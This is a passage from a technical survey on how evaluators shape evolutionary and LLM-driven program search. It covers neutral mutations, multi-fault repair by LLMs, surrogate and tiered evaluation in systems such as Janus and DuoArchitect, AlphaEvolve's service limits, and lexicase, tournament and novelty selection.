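The share that still passes also depends on the tests. For a fixed set of edited programs, adding a test can lower this share but never raise it. Schulte and colleagues measured the effect on bubble sort, a simple sorting program. When they required only that the program compile and run without crashing, 84.8 per cent of the edited versions passed. When they used ten tests that check the output, about 27 per cent passed. Out of 100 random edits, then, roughly 15 stop the program from running, 58 leave a program that runs but sorts wrongly, and 27 leave a working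 sorter, so an evaluator that checked only for crashes would accept about two faulty sorters for every working one.

Across the whole collection, programs with more thorough tests had fewer survivors.

| Programs | Tests per program | Average share still passing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 sorting programs | 10, covering every statement | 26.7% |
| 4 benchmark programs for research on testing | 1,608 to 13,494 | 29.8% |
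| 14 larger programs | 5 to 360, often covering under half the statements | 43.7% |

Schulte and colleagues conclude that weak tests do not fully explain the survivors, and the first two rows support this conclusion. The overall average is less reliable because the highest figure, 90.4 per cent, comes from an image library whose ten tests execute only 15 per cent of its statements. A survival rate of a little over a quarter is a safer estimate for well-tested programs.

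Schulte and colleagues also examined 35 neutral versions of bubble sort by hand and found that all of them sorted correctly. Twelve differed only in the spaces they printed, ten changed internal variables without consequence, and six did unnecessary work. One had lost an optimisation. An evaluator that timed the programs would probably give that version a lower score even though it sorts correctly, so whether an edit is neutral depends on the evaluator.

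### Are neutral changes waste or useful drift?

Programmers use mutation testing to check a test suite by introducing small faults into a program and seeing whether the tests catch them. They treat a changed program that passes as a sign of a missing test, unless it is equivalent to the original. Schulte and colleagues object that two programs can behave differently and both be correct. Suppose a function must return the smallest of three numbers. One version compares the numbers directly, and another sorts the list and returns the first entry. The two may give different answers for a list of four numbers, but the specification doesn't cover such lists. A test that told the versions apart would reject a correct program.

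A neutral candidate takes as long to evaluate as any other but doesn't improve the score. The argument in favour of neutral candidates comes from biology. In 1968 the geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed that most of the mutations that accumulate in a population have no effect on fitness. Later biologists argued that these neutral mutations help evolution by gradually bringing a population within reach of new traits.

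Schulte and colleagues tested whether programs can drift in this way. They started from a sorting program of fewer than 200 assembly instructions and added neutral edits one at a time, keeping 100 versions at each step. After 250 edits they still had 100 working versions. The share of further edits that were neutral had also risen, partly because the programs had accumulated useless instructions. It rose slightly even when no version could be longer than the original. The experiment covers only one small program, but it shows that the flat region around that program is large and a search can cross it.

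In a second experiment, Schulte and colleagues tested whether neutral versions can be better than the original program. They planted five faults in each of 11 programs and kept one hidden test per fault. They then made 5,000 neutral versions of each program, using only the original tests to judge neutrality. In eight programs, at least one version passed a hidden test and so repaired a fault that the original tests had missed. In total, the versions repaired 12 of the 55 faults.

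This is one of the few counts that give a rate of improvement. Of 55,000 neutral versions, 207 repaired a fault, or about 1 in 270. If a third of all edits are neutral, that is about 1 in 800 edits. The rate applies to programs with five known faults, some of which random edits could easily undo, for instance by deleting a superfluous statement. Two programs accounted for 136 of the 207 repairs, and three had none. Repaired versions got the same results on the original tests as every other neutral version, so a search using only those tests could not have selected them.

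How much drift helps depends on whether the score can guide the next step. Suppose an improvement needs two edits in a certain order, the first edit is neutral, and 1,000 edits are possible at each step. Trying both edits at once means searching up to a million combinations. A search that keeps neutral versions can discard first edits that break the program. If a third of the first edits survive, about 333,000 combinations remain. Drift reduces the search only by this factor of three because it removes broken programs without identifying the correct edit among the survivors. If the score rose after the correct first edit, the search would need at most 2,000 tests.

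Earlier experiments that Schulte and colleagues review also had mixed results. Neutral changes helped in the evolution of digital circuits, but in a study of robot movement, periods of neutral change did not measurably improve a population's ability to evolve. Drift seems worth allowing when evaluation takes little compute and the selection rule keeps programs with equal scores, but a more informative score helps much more.

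### Several repairs in one step

An LLM can make several related changes at once, which reduces the need for neutral steps in between. Lehman, Jain and colleagues tested this in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), before LLM-based code search became widespread. They used an existing type of model trained on code changes from the code-sharing website GitHub, together with programmers' short descriptions of each change. The model had 300 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

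The main test used a function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. Lehman and colleagues introduced up to five faults. The first four each misnamed an input variable, and the fifth replaced division by two with division by three. They measured how often a single mutation produced a correct function. The random method replaced individual elements of the program, which suited these faults because none altered the program's structure. The LLM received the faulty code with the message "Fixed bugs."

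The random method's success rate fell exponentially as the number of faults rose. With all five faults, it failed in all 100,000 trials. The rate falls this way because the chances of correcting each fault multiply. For example, if a mutation has an independent one-in-ten chance of correcting each fault, it corrects all five once in 100,000 attempts on average. Zero successes in 100,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 100,000.

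The LLM repaired all five faults in some of its trials. Its success rate hardly changed from one fault to four and dropped only with the fifth, which was a different kind of fault. A model that recognises one wrong variable name can correct all of the first four, so for the LLM they amount to a single fault. In another task, where the faults were plus signs changed to minus signs, adding a second fault considerably lowered the success rate of random mutation but did not change the LLM's. Larger models that OpenAI offered at the time did at least as well as the small one.

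The comparison favours the LLM in some respects. The function included a comment describing its purpose, which the random method could not use, and wrong variable names are a common mistake in human code. Lehman and colleagues also counted only complete repairs made in one step, whereas an evolutionary search normally takes many steps. But extra steps help only if the score rises along the way. In the Python version of this function, a single wrong name causes a crash, so the score would stay at zero until every name was right. The experiment shows that the LLM has a real advantage in such cases, but it does not measure how often an LLM improves a program that already works.

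### What 121 searches with LLMs produced

Records of complete searches come closer to answering that question. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoTrace, a dataset of 121 runs with 10,672 unique programs. The runs used four systems (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) and five LLMs on six mathematical tasks and ten programming contest problems. Each run lasted 100 rounds.

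Pelleriti and colleagues sorted the edits into nine types, many of which can occur in the same edit.

| Edit type | What changes |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Numerical settings only |
| Local refinement | A detail within an existing routine |
| Architectural change | A central part of the algorithm, replaced by a different approach |
| Composition | A new component, added to the existing ones |
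| Efficiency | The same result at lower cost |
| Bug fix | A defect, such as a missing check |
| Pruning | A component, removed |
| Refactor | The arrangement of the code, with the same behaviour |
| External dependency | An outside software library, added or removed |

An LLM assigned the types. On a sample of 200 edits, its labels matched a human's exactly 74.5 per cent of the time. Changes to numerical settings were the most common type, but other types were more likely to raise the score. The odds of raising the score were 1.61 times as high for edits that improved efficiency as for other edits, and 1.55 times as high for changes to the algorithm. Adding or removing a library had the highest ratio, 3.58, but this figure comes from 104 edits and uses the one label on which the LLM and the human did not agree well.

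Much of the numerical tuning doesn't need an LLM. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of a run and adjusted only their numbers with a standard optimisation method, using 24 evaluations per program. This raised the score of 22 of the 36 programs. In 13 of the 15 cases they compared with the run's final best program, the tuned program equalled or beat it.

The median path from the seed to the best program was only four parent-to-child steps on the contest problems and six on the mathematical tasks. A typical run produced about 100 programs, so about 95 were not ancestors of the best one. Pelleriti and colleagues describe most of the budget as spent on dead branches. On the contest problems, the typical run found its best program about halfway through.

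Ideas from a dead branch can still reach the winner if one of the branch's programs appears in a prompt alongside the parent. The length of the path doesn't give the hit rate, because a program on a dead branch may still have improved on its parent.

GEPA rejected 1,708 of its 2,137 programs, or 80 per cent, while the other three systems recorded no rejections. The difference reflects how each system decides which programs to keep, so these counts can't be used to compare how many programs were broken.

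A replay experiment gives a better idea of how often LLM proposals run. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments when a run had found a new best program and sent the same prompt to an LLM ten more times. For the typical prompt, all ten replies ran and passed the evaluator's validity checks, although for one prompt only half did. The replies almost never reproduced the original program, and their median score was 76 per cent of the original's. All the prompts came from moments when the search had just succeeded, so the share of valid programs may be lower elsewhere.

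The searches also brought back code they had deleted. In the median run, about 30 per cent of the lines that the model added matched lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, typically five rounds before. One search changed a setting from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old value a few rounds later, then deleted and restored it again. According to the appendix, the 30 per cent also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments or spacing. Exact copies therefore make up less than 30 per cent, although the abstract describes all the repeated lines as such.

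The share of repeated lines grew during 118 of the 121 runs. Some growth is expected, because deleted lines accumulate and a new line has more of them to match. Restoring a line can also make sense if deleting it lowered the score. But testing the same setting again on nearly the same program uses an evaluation and yields little information.

### What changed with LLMs

Repetition could come from the selection rule, which keeps returning to the same parents, or from the model. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, separated the two by removing selection. They had an LLM change a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid result. The programs, written in a simple language made for the purpose, steered an agent around a grid. Gurkan and colleagues counted both different programs and different structures, where a structure leaves out details such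 as whether the agent turns left or right.

In a typical chain of 300 changes, random mutation produced about 270 different programs with 143 structures. The LLM chains had a median of about ten structures, and many ended up alternating between a few programs. An LLM left to drift may therefore explore much less than random edits do.

The effect depended heavily on the prompt and the model. A request for "exploratory modifications" led to an average of 140 structures, while a request for "a small mutation" led to 1.7. Some chains with Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at a single structure. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached as many as 225, more than random mutation did. Gurkan and colleagues ran each combination of model and prompt only once in this comparison, and a richer programming language might give different results.

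Less variety need not mean worse results. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 LLMs on eight tasks, with 72,000 candidates in total. Only some of the tasks involved code, and most of the models were older ones such as GPT-4o. Models that produced more novel candidates did not reach better final scores. The most successful models made frequent small improvements and increasingly concentrated on one region of the search space. The link between frequent improvements and a good final score is partly built in, because the final score is the sum of the improvements, but the finding about novelty doesn't have this weakness.

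LLMs have therefore changed how candidates typically fail. A random edit to a well-tested program breaks it more than two-thirds of the time. An LLM can make several changes that fit together, and its programs usually run, at least with prompts like those in the replay experiment. But most of these programs contribute nothing traceable to the final result, and some repeat earlier attempts.

This makes fast filters less effective. In the three-stage cascade described earlier, with tests of 1, 100 and 10,000 seconds, the average candidate took 111 seconds when a tenth passed each of the first two tests. If nine in ten LLM candidates pass the first test and a tenth of those pass the second, the average rises to 991 seconds. The LLM must then find improvements about nine times as often to keep the evaluation time per improvement the same.

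## How working systems pay for evaluation

Working systems use anywhere from a few seconds to about 100 hours of computing to evaluate one candidate, which limits how many candidates they can try. Most programs from an LLM at least run, so a filter that rejects only broken programs saves little. Several systems from 2026 therefore estimate how good a candidate is with tests that need little computing. Such a test helps only if it ranks candidates in roughly the same order as the full evaluation.

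### From a million quick evaluations to thousands of slow ones

To handle FunSearch's roughly one million samples, Romera-Paredes and colleagues typically ran 15 samplers, which requested programs from the model, and 150 evaluators, which tested them on ordinary processors. The evaluators could all fit on five servers. The researchers preferred a fast model to a slower one that wrote better code, and found that the exact choice of model made little difference.

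Novikov and colleagues put FunSearch's limit at 20 minutes on one processor per evaluation. The million evaluations would have taken the 93 days calculated earlier if each had run that long, so most were presumably much shorter. Some problems also needed many separate runs. Four of 140 runs found the record cap set, so a user needs about 100 runs for a 95 per cent chance of finding it at least once. Every run on the easier problem of admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones, improved on the previous best bound.

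AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, and Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 compute-hours, summed across machines, to evaluate each one. At these limits, a million FunSearch evaluations would take about 333,000 processor-hours, and 5,000 AlphaEvolve evaluations would take 500,000 compute-hours. These totals are similar in size, although the units differ somewhat because AlphaEvolve can use specialised chips, and neither system has to run at its limit. AlphaEvolve can use 300 times as much computing time on each candidate because it tests about 200 times fewer candidates.

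How fast an evaluator must be therefore depends on the hit rate. A search that finds improvements 200 times as often can use 200 times as much computing time per candidate. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did better with stronger LLMs. It combines a quick model that supplies many ideas with a stronger one that supplies fewer but better ideas. But AlphaEvolve also differs from FunSearch in other ways, such as how much information its prompts contain, and the drop in samples does not measure either system's hit rate.

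The evaluator still has to run unattended. If a person spent ten minutes on each of 5,000 candidates, the search would take 833 hours of their work, or about 21 weeks at 40 hours a week. An automatic evaluation can take 100 hours without using any of that person's time.

### Keeping slow evaluations from stalling the search

AlphaEvolve first runs each new candidate on a small scale to catch faulty programs early. The user can add an evaluation cascade whose test cases get harder at each stage. Novikov and colleagues do not report how many good candidates fail these tests.

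A slow evaluation also delays everything that builds on its result. One of AlphaEvolve's programs for matrix multiplication took 15 mutations to develop. If these had come one after another and each evaluation had taken 100 hours on one machine, the evaluations would have taken about nine weeks in total. Splitting each evaluation evenly across 100 machines would have reduced the total to 15 hours.

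Each candidate program searches for ways to multiply matrices of a given size with as few multiplications of numbers as possible. The evaluator runs the program from several random starting points, and these runs are easy to divide among separate machines. It records the smallest number of multiplications found and the share of starting points that reached this number. The search can then still make progress by raising the share while the smallest number stays the same.

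Running a candidate can take far longer than checking what it finds. For many mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues gave each candidate a fixed time to search, for example 1,000 seconds. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the time to verify AlphaEvolve's procedure for 4 × 4 matrices at about 0.7 milliseconds. Shortening the search time makes evaluation faster, but the user may then miss programs that need longer to produce good results.

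When the candidate is an AI agent, a program that calls an LLM to carry out tasks, evaluation itself requires LLM calls. *EvoDuet* (2026) lists the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system, among those that optimise agents' code. To score an agent, an evaluator has to run it on many tasks. In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026), each run proposed 80 agent programs, and a full evaluation tried every program on 300 test items. That makes 24,000 attempts per run, so evaluation accounts for most of the LLM use.

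### Three levels of tests for a hardware design

Quick tests can save a lot of time when the full test takes more than a day. *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy* (Kon, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes DuoArchitect, a system developed mainly at Google that evolves prefetchers. These are the parts of a processor that guess which data a program will need next and load it into the cache, a small, fast memory. A simulator tests each design on traces, which are recordings of how real programs use memory. DuoArchitect builds on DuoDiscover, a framework that combines fast and slow evaluators. DuoDiscover originally targeted software tasks, which take a tenth to a hundredth as long to evaluate as prefetchers.

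In DuoArchitect, LLM agents write the designs, which then pass through three levels of tests. The main run lasted about 13 days.

| Test | Contents | Time per design | Designs tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local check | Chosen by the agent | 1 second to 34 minutes | About 19,800 |
| Search set | 131 single-core traces and 14 or 15 four-core combinations | 2 to 3.6 hours | 1,521 |
| Official evaluation | 610 single-core traces and 483 four-core combinations | 25 to 28.5 hours | 22 |

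About one design in 13 went on from the local checks to the search set. Only designs that set a new record on that set went on to the official evaluation. The agents never saw the official results, so this evaluation checked the search without influencing it.

If the agents had waited for an official evaluation after every change, they could have made only 11 or 12 successive changes in 13 days. The saving in computing is harder to estimate. Runs of this kind used between 50,000 and 133,000 core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core working for an hour) on search-set tests. If the main run was at the top of this range, each test took about 87 core-hours, and testing all 19,800 designs would have taken about 1.7 million. That is roughly 12 times what the run used for local checks and search-set tests together. This estimate probably overstates the saving, because the agents would be unlikely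 to submit every rough draft for a longer test.

Kon and colleagues also measured whether the shorter tests rank designs in the same order as the longer ones. They used Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of designs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. To choose the search set, Kon and colleagues scored eight published prefetchers in several ways. Simulating a shorter stretch of each trace gave τ = 0.857, so 26 of the 28 pairs kept their order. Using fewer traces gave τ = 0.50, or 21 of 28 pairs, and put a different design in first place. They therefore kept all 131 traces available for the search and simulated only a tenth of the official length.

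The local checks were less reliable. The agents started from a check with 56 traces but could change it freely, and produced 202 versions. The table compares the local checks' rankings with those of the search set, for pairs of designs that differed by at least 0.1 per cent.

| Traces in the local check | Speed compared with the search set | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 3 times faster | 19 of 22 (86%) |
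| 16 to 20 | 26 times faster | 55 of 71 (77%) |
| 7 to 15 | 65 times faster | 142 of 250 (57%) |
| 6 or fewer | 59 times faster | 67 of 135 (50%) |

Kon and colleagues recommend checks with 16 to 56 traces, but 385 of the 478 recorded pairs come from checks with 15 or fewer. Those checks got the order right only 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. The agents had apparently given up most of the accuracy for speed.

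Predictions of improvement were more accurate. When a working local check indicated that a design was better, the design also did better on the search set in 60 of 69 cases. Kon and colleagues argue that poor local checks couldn't harm the run, because every surviving design still had to do well on the search set. This protects against bad designs that a local check accepts, but it doesn't recover good designs that a local check rejects. Nobody knows how many good designs were rejected, because about 18,300 designs never reached the search set.

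The agents also used simulations that needed little compute to decide what to build. One agent changed its copy of the simulator so that looking up memory addresses took no time, which sped up Google's traces by 7 to 19 per cent. It then found that keeping the lookup tables in one level of the cache helped, but keeping them in another made almost no difference. The resulting design change raised the search-set score by 1.24 per cent. These experiments couldn't inflate a design's score, because the later tests used a clean copy of the simulator.

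In the official evaluation, the simulated processor ran 9.2 per cent faster with the final design than with the standard prefetchers. The human-designed winner of a 2026 competition gave a gain of 3.5 per cent. On a version of the processor with smaller caches, the final design's gain was 14.0 per cent on the 14 four-core combinations in the search set and 12.0 per cent on 469 others. Tests that took less computation had therefore led to a design that also worked on programs the search had never used.

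### Evaluators that change during the search

DuoArchitect's local checks still simulate the processor. Janus, by Liu and colleagues, instead uses surrogate evaluators, programs that predict the result of an expensive evaluation. An LLM writes these programs, using equations and conditions that reflect knowledge of the subject. Janus then adjusts the numbers in them to fit an archive of real results. A fixed surrogate can become misleading once the search moves away from the examples used to build it, so Janus keeps revising its surrogates as real results arrive.

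The search repeats the following steps, though not all of them equally often:

1. The LLM writes new candidates from parents that already have real scores.
2. Several surrogates score each candidate, and Janus places it in a waiting pool.
3. Janus chooses a candidate from the pool for real evaluation. It favours high predicted quality, but also uncertain predictions and unusual code.
4. The real result goes into the archive. The candidate can become a parent only if this result is valid.
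5. Janus refits the surrogates to the archive, asks the LLM for new ones and keeps those that are best at identifying the top candidates.

Janus also records how well each surrogate's recommendations turn out for a particular group of similar programs. The surrogate's credit for that group is

(1 − α)·F + α·g, with α = n / (n + κ).

Here F measures how well the surrogate ranks the archive, g measures the success of its recommendations in the group, n is how many of those recommendations have real results, and κ is a constant. If κ is 5, for example, the recommendations count for half of the credit after five real results and for 80 per cent after 20. Surrogates with more credit have more influence on the next choice.

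Janus occasionally sends a candidate to the real evaluator without using the surrogates, so a good candidate can still be evaluated even if every surrogate would score it too low. DuoArchitect's local checks lack this protection.

Liu and colleagues tested whether an LLM's knowledge makes for better surrogates. They gave an LLM-written surrogate and five standard statistical models the same 12 simulations of a computer network, then used each to predict how many computers can send data at once before the network starts losing it. In eight new settings, the LLM-written surrogate was off by an average of half a step on the scale of computer counts tested, while the best standard model was off by 2.1 steps.

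They then ran Janus on five design tasks, with three runs per method and task. They compared it with a search without surrogates, which sent every candidate to the real evaluator. The table shows how many real evaluations each method needed to reach 99 per cent of the surrogate-free search's final improvement.

| Task | Without surrogates | Janus | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast battery charging | 82 | 32 | 61% |
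| Network traffic control | 222 | 100 | 55% |
| Optical wavelength splitter | 48 | 40 | 17% |
| Chemical reactor control | 15 | 3 | 80% |
| Delivery of perishable goods | 29 | 5 | 83% |

The average reduction is 59.1 per cent. The two largest percentages come from savings of only 12 and 24 evaluations. The optical task shows that the benefit can be small. The real evaluator for battery charging was also a computer model. Liu and colleagues estimate that testing a physical battery takes about four days. The saving should matter most for slow physical tests like this, but the experiments don't show whether it would be as large there.

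For three of the tasks, Liu and colleagues compared how well the original surrogate and a later version picked out the best candidates from the same 40, none of which had been used to fit either version. They used NDCG@3, which ranges from 0 to 1 and indicates how well a surrogate's top three match the true top three. The score rose from 0.69 to 0.97 for battery charging, from 0 to 0.69 for network traffic and from 0.61 to 0.92 for the optical task.

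A poor surrogate can make the search perform worse than having no surrogate. Liu and colleagues also tried a standard statistical surrogate that evaluated programs by how similar their code was to earlier candidates. In four of the five tasks, it led to worse results than the search without surrogates. Programs with similar code can perform very differently, for instance when they differ by a single number.

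### More accurate tests as the search converges

A search can also start with rough tests and make them more accurate later. Baskaran, Hebbar and colleagues use this approach in *Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents*, for agents that build machine-learning models. A full test requires a complete training run, while a rough one uses less data or fewer training steps. Their system tests every candidate under the same conditions, because scores aren't comparable if each candidate defines its own test. It makes the tests more accurate as the search converges.

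Accuracy matters more late in a search because the remaining candidates are often closer in quality. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The scores will almost always rank two candidates correctly if their true quality differs by 5 points, but only 64 per cent of the time if it differs by half a point. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.2 points raises this to 96 per cent, but if each score is an average of independent measurements, it takes 25 times as many of them. The extra testing would waste computing while the candidates still differ by several points.

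The direct evidence for the method is thin. Baskaran and colleagues report one run on one task, predicting the air pressure in a medical ventilator. The run reached an average error of 0.1354 within 12 hours, and this was better than all earlier methods. One run isn't enough to separate the effect of the changing tests from luck or from the strengths of the underlying search system. Some support comes from computational physics, where *CADAQUES* (2026) found that starting with rough calculations and refining them with more accurate ones gave smaller errors than using accurate calculations throughout, at the budget studied.

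The principle also works for whole runs. Gupta, Lei and colleagues found that early progress predicts how well a run will end (*Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, 2026). They started several search systems on a problem, stopped the weaker runs and moved their computing budget to the stronger ones. With the same total budget, this did better than choosing one system at random or dividing the budget without looking at early results.

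### What AlphaEvolve's users have to supply

Google Cloud offers AlphaEvolve as a service, but the customer supplies the evaluator. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the customer's software fetches each candidate, runs it and sends back the scores. A lock on the candidate prevents two machines from testing it at the same time.

The service's limits determine how long an evaluation can reasonably take. One experiment can test up to 100,000 programs, handle up to 30 at a time and last up to seven days. Handling 30 programs at a time for seven days gives 5,040 hours in total, so an experiment can reach 100,000 programs only if each takes about three minutes or less, including the time to generate it. If each takes an hour, the maximum is about 5,000. A 100-hour evaluation on a single machine would leave no time for a second generation, so the customer would have to divide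 the work among many machines. The default settings are much smaller, with 100 programs, one at a time, within 24 hours, which leaves about 14 minutes per program.

Google Cloud recommends continuous scores rather than a simple pass or fail. The service always maximises the score, so it would favour slow programs if given the plain running time. A customer who wants a faster program has to submit the running time as a negative number.

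### Whether another evaluator would have done better

Reports on working systems show what was feasible with one evaluator, but seldom what would have happened with another, because long searches are expensive to repeat. Gupta and colleagues note that researchers often compare discovery systems on too few runs to tell a real advantage from chance. Comparisons also define the budget differently. *AgentDiscover* (2026) includes comparisons at equal spending on LLMs, while Liu and colleagues allow each method the same number of real evaluations. A system that uses the LLM little but needs long evaluations would look better when LLM spending is held equal.

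Kon and colleagues compared DuoArchitect with three separate agents that used the same LLM. On the main single-core test, with the same amount of computing for the tests, DuoArchitect improved speed by 6.4 per cent and the best separate agent by 5.8 per cent. This comparison concerns coordination between agents and doesn't measure how much the local checks contributed.

In Kon and colleagues' main run, the evaluator tested candidates on a simulated processor with two of its caches halved. In each of two other runs, only one cache was halved. The main run's design did best overall at every cache size. On a processor with full-size caches, it improved speed by 9.2 per cent, compared with 7.1 and 8.0 per cent for the others. Kon and colleagues suggest that large caches hide the slowdown from loading unnecessary data, so a search with small caches finds more efficient designs. Each design came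 from a single run, so part of the difference could be chance.

Liu and colleagues made a more direct comparison by switching off parts of Janus while keeping the number of real evaluations the same. When Janus could no longer evolve new surrogates, the final improvement was 13 per cent smaller on the network task and 34 per cent smaller on the optical task. When it used one surrogate instead of several, the improvement was 15 and 48 per cent smaller, respectively. Results on the optical task varied considerably between runs, so the percentages for that task are imprecise.

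Researchers can compare evaluators with less compute by replaying old searches. In 24 of the runs in *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, every candidate has results for all 300 test items. Researchers can use these records to find which candidates an evaluator that used fewer items would have preferred, without running any candidate again. But if that evaluator had chosen a different parent, the LLM would have written different candidates from it, and the records contain no scores for those.

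## Experiments on single scores, score vectors and several evaluators

An evaluator that runs a program on several tests can add up the results or return them separately as a score vector. The tests take equally long either way, but the search may choose different parents. The table shows three programs, their scores out of 10 on four tests, and how they fare under four selection rules.

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Mean | Weighted sum | In the Pareto set | Chance under lexicase |
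|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 6.5 | 8.6 | Yes | 1/3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 6.5 | 4.4 | Yes | 1/2 |
| C | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7.0 | 7.6 | Yes | 1/6 |

C ranks first by the mean, but A ranks first by the weighted sum, which gives 40 per cent of the weight to each of the first two tests and 10 per cent to each of the others.

Pareto dominance often leaves several programs to choose from. One program dominates another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. For example, C would dominate a program with scores of 9, 6, 5 and 6. None of the three programs in the table dominates another, so all three belong to the Pareto set, and the search needs another rule to choose between them.

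Lexicase selection applies the tests one at a time in random order and keeps only the programs that do best on each. Only A survives if test 2 comes first, and only B survives if test 3 or 4 does. If test 1 comes first, A and C tie, and then A survives if test 2 is next, while C survives if test 3 or 4 is next. The search draws a new order for every parent, so over many draws all three programs will have offspring.

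### What a total hides

Four whole-number scores from 0 to 10 can form 14,641 different vectors but only 41 different totals. A and B have the same total, although they do well on different tests. Krzysztof Krawiec, a researcher in genetic programming, calls this loss of information the "evaluation bottleneck". A program that combined A's code for the first two tests with B's code for the last two might score 10 on every test, but a search that always builds on the program with the highest mean would use neither A nor B.

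Adjusting the weights doesn't always help someone who wants a balanced program. Suppose C also scored 6 on test 1, and so 6 on every test. Neither A nor B would dominate it, but no set of weights could put it first. The scores of A and B average 6.5 on each test, so at least one of them always gets a weighted sum of 6.5 or more, while C gets 6. Ranking programs by their worst score would put C first, because A and B each have a score of 3.

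Lexicase would not choose this version of C either, because it is not the best on any test. *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) describes the programs that lexicase can select as the boundaries of the Pareto set. Lexicase is therefore better suited to a search that needs specialists to build on than to one that needs a compromise as its final result.

Weights also set an exchange rate between criteria, and the rate can be hard to see. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, used OpenEvolve and two similar systems on ten problems from computer systems research. One task was to reorder a table before an LLM reads it row by row, so that consecutive requests share as much of their opening text as possible and the LLM can reuse earlier work. The score was

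0.95·h + 0.05 / (1 + t),

where h is the share of text that the LLM can reuse and t is the running time of the reordering program. Cheng and colleagues describe this as an equally weighted average, but the weights are 19 to 1. Reducing t from 3 to 1 raises the score as much as 1.3 percentage points of extra reuse. Reducing it from 30 to 10 is also a threefold speed-up, but is worth only 0.3 points. The search still found a program that ran about three times as fast as the published method with a similar level of reuse.

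### Lexicase against tournament selection

Genetic programming usually chooses parents by tournament selection, which draws a few programs at random and picks the one with the best total score. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) reports that lexicase outperformed tournament selection and other rules on two standard collections of programming tasks, PSB1 (Thomas Helmuth and Lee Spector, 2015) and PSB2. The usual explanation is that lexicase selects specialists more often and so keeps a wider range of score vectors in the population.

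Lexicase has no settings of its own, but *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* describes population size and the number of generations as "hidden" parameters. A small search may never select a useful specialist. For example, if each of 100 tests has a different best program, a search that picks 100 parents will miss about 37 of these programs. The choice of tests also affects selection. Lexicase has no explicit weights, but ten tests of one ability count for more than two tests of another. If the evaluator in the example had eight more tests like test 3, B's chance of selection would rise from 50 to 83 per cent.

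With down-sampling, the evaluator uses only a random subset of the tests in each generation, so the search can evaluate more candidates with the same amount of testing. If the subset is a tenth of the tests, it can evaluate ten times as many programs.

Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025), in *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, compared the two selection rules with and without down-sampling on symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data points. The error on a data point can take any value, so programs rarely tie exactly, and ordinary lexicase would nearly always select a program based on the first point alone. They therefore used ε-lexicase, which also keeps programs whose error is within a small margin of the best.

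Geiger and colleagues made 30 runs per setting, each with 500 programs and 2,000 generations. The down-sampled runs used 10 per cent of the training data in each generation, which on the synthetic problems was 7 points instead of 70. Researchers usually give such runs more generations to use the evaluations this saves, but Geiger and colleagues gave them the same number. Selection in these runs therefore relied on a tenth as many test results.

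| Measure, on the synthetic problems | All training data | 10 per cent per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Error on new data | ε-lexicase clearly better on two of three problems | Little difference between the rules |
| Variety of score vectors | Highest with ε-lexicase, lowest with tournaments | Much higher than before with tournaments, lower than before with ε-lexicase |
| Program size | Up to four times as large with tournaments | Much smaller with tournaments, smallest with ε-lexicase |

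Down-sampling usually reduced the error on new data or left it unchanged. A formula that fits the noise in one sample tends to do badly on the next, so changing the sample discourages overfitting. The main exception was a noise-free problem with five input variables, all relevant, where the full data gave better results. When Geiger and colleagues added irrelevant variables to this problem, the down-sampled runs did better.

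They also tested four real data sets. Down-sampling made no notable difference on the two smallest. On the largest, with 124 variables, tournament selection with informed down-sampling had the lowest median error. Informed down-sampling uses results from the population to pick a more varied subset of the data.

The three programs in the first table suggest why down-sampling helps tournaments so much. When all four tests are used, C always has the highest total. When two tests are drawn at random, A, B and C each win a third of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. Changing the subset lets specialists win some of the time, even though the selection rule still uses a total.

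Geiger and colleagues conclude that tournament selection with down-sampling is the better choice for symbolic regression, because it gives similar results to ε-lexicase and runs considerably faster. This may not hold for program synthesis, where lexicase first succeeded. Earlier studies of program synthesis found little or no reduction in overfitting when they combined lexicase with random down-sampling. The speed argument is also weaker now that *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* has presented a faster variant, which solved about as many program synthesis problems as ordinary lexicase. When both used down-sampling, the variant did significantly better on two problems.

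The tenfold saving is also partly theoretical, because Geiger and colleagues still needed the best program's error on all the training data to record it for each generation. A working system could make this check less often, but it must eventually test the leading programs in full.

### Selecting for novelty

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley removed the score from selection. Their method, novelty search, favours programs that behave differently from earlier ones and uses the goal only to recognise a solution. In a maze, for example, a score based on distance to the exit may lead a simulated robot into a dead end near it. Novelty search rewards the robot for reaching new places, including those on a detour. In 2010 Lehman and Stanley applied the method to genetic programming and reported better results than with ordinary scores, both on a misleading maze and on a standard task in which a simulated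 ant follows a trail of food. The programs evolved with novelty search were also smaller.

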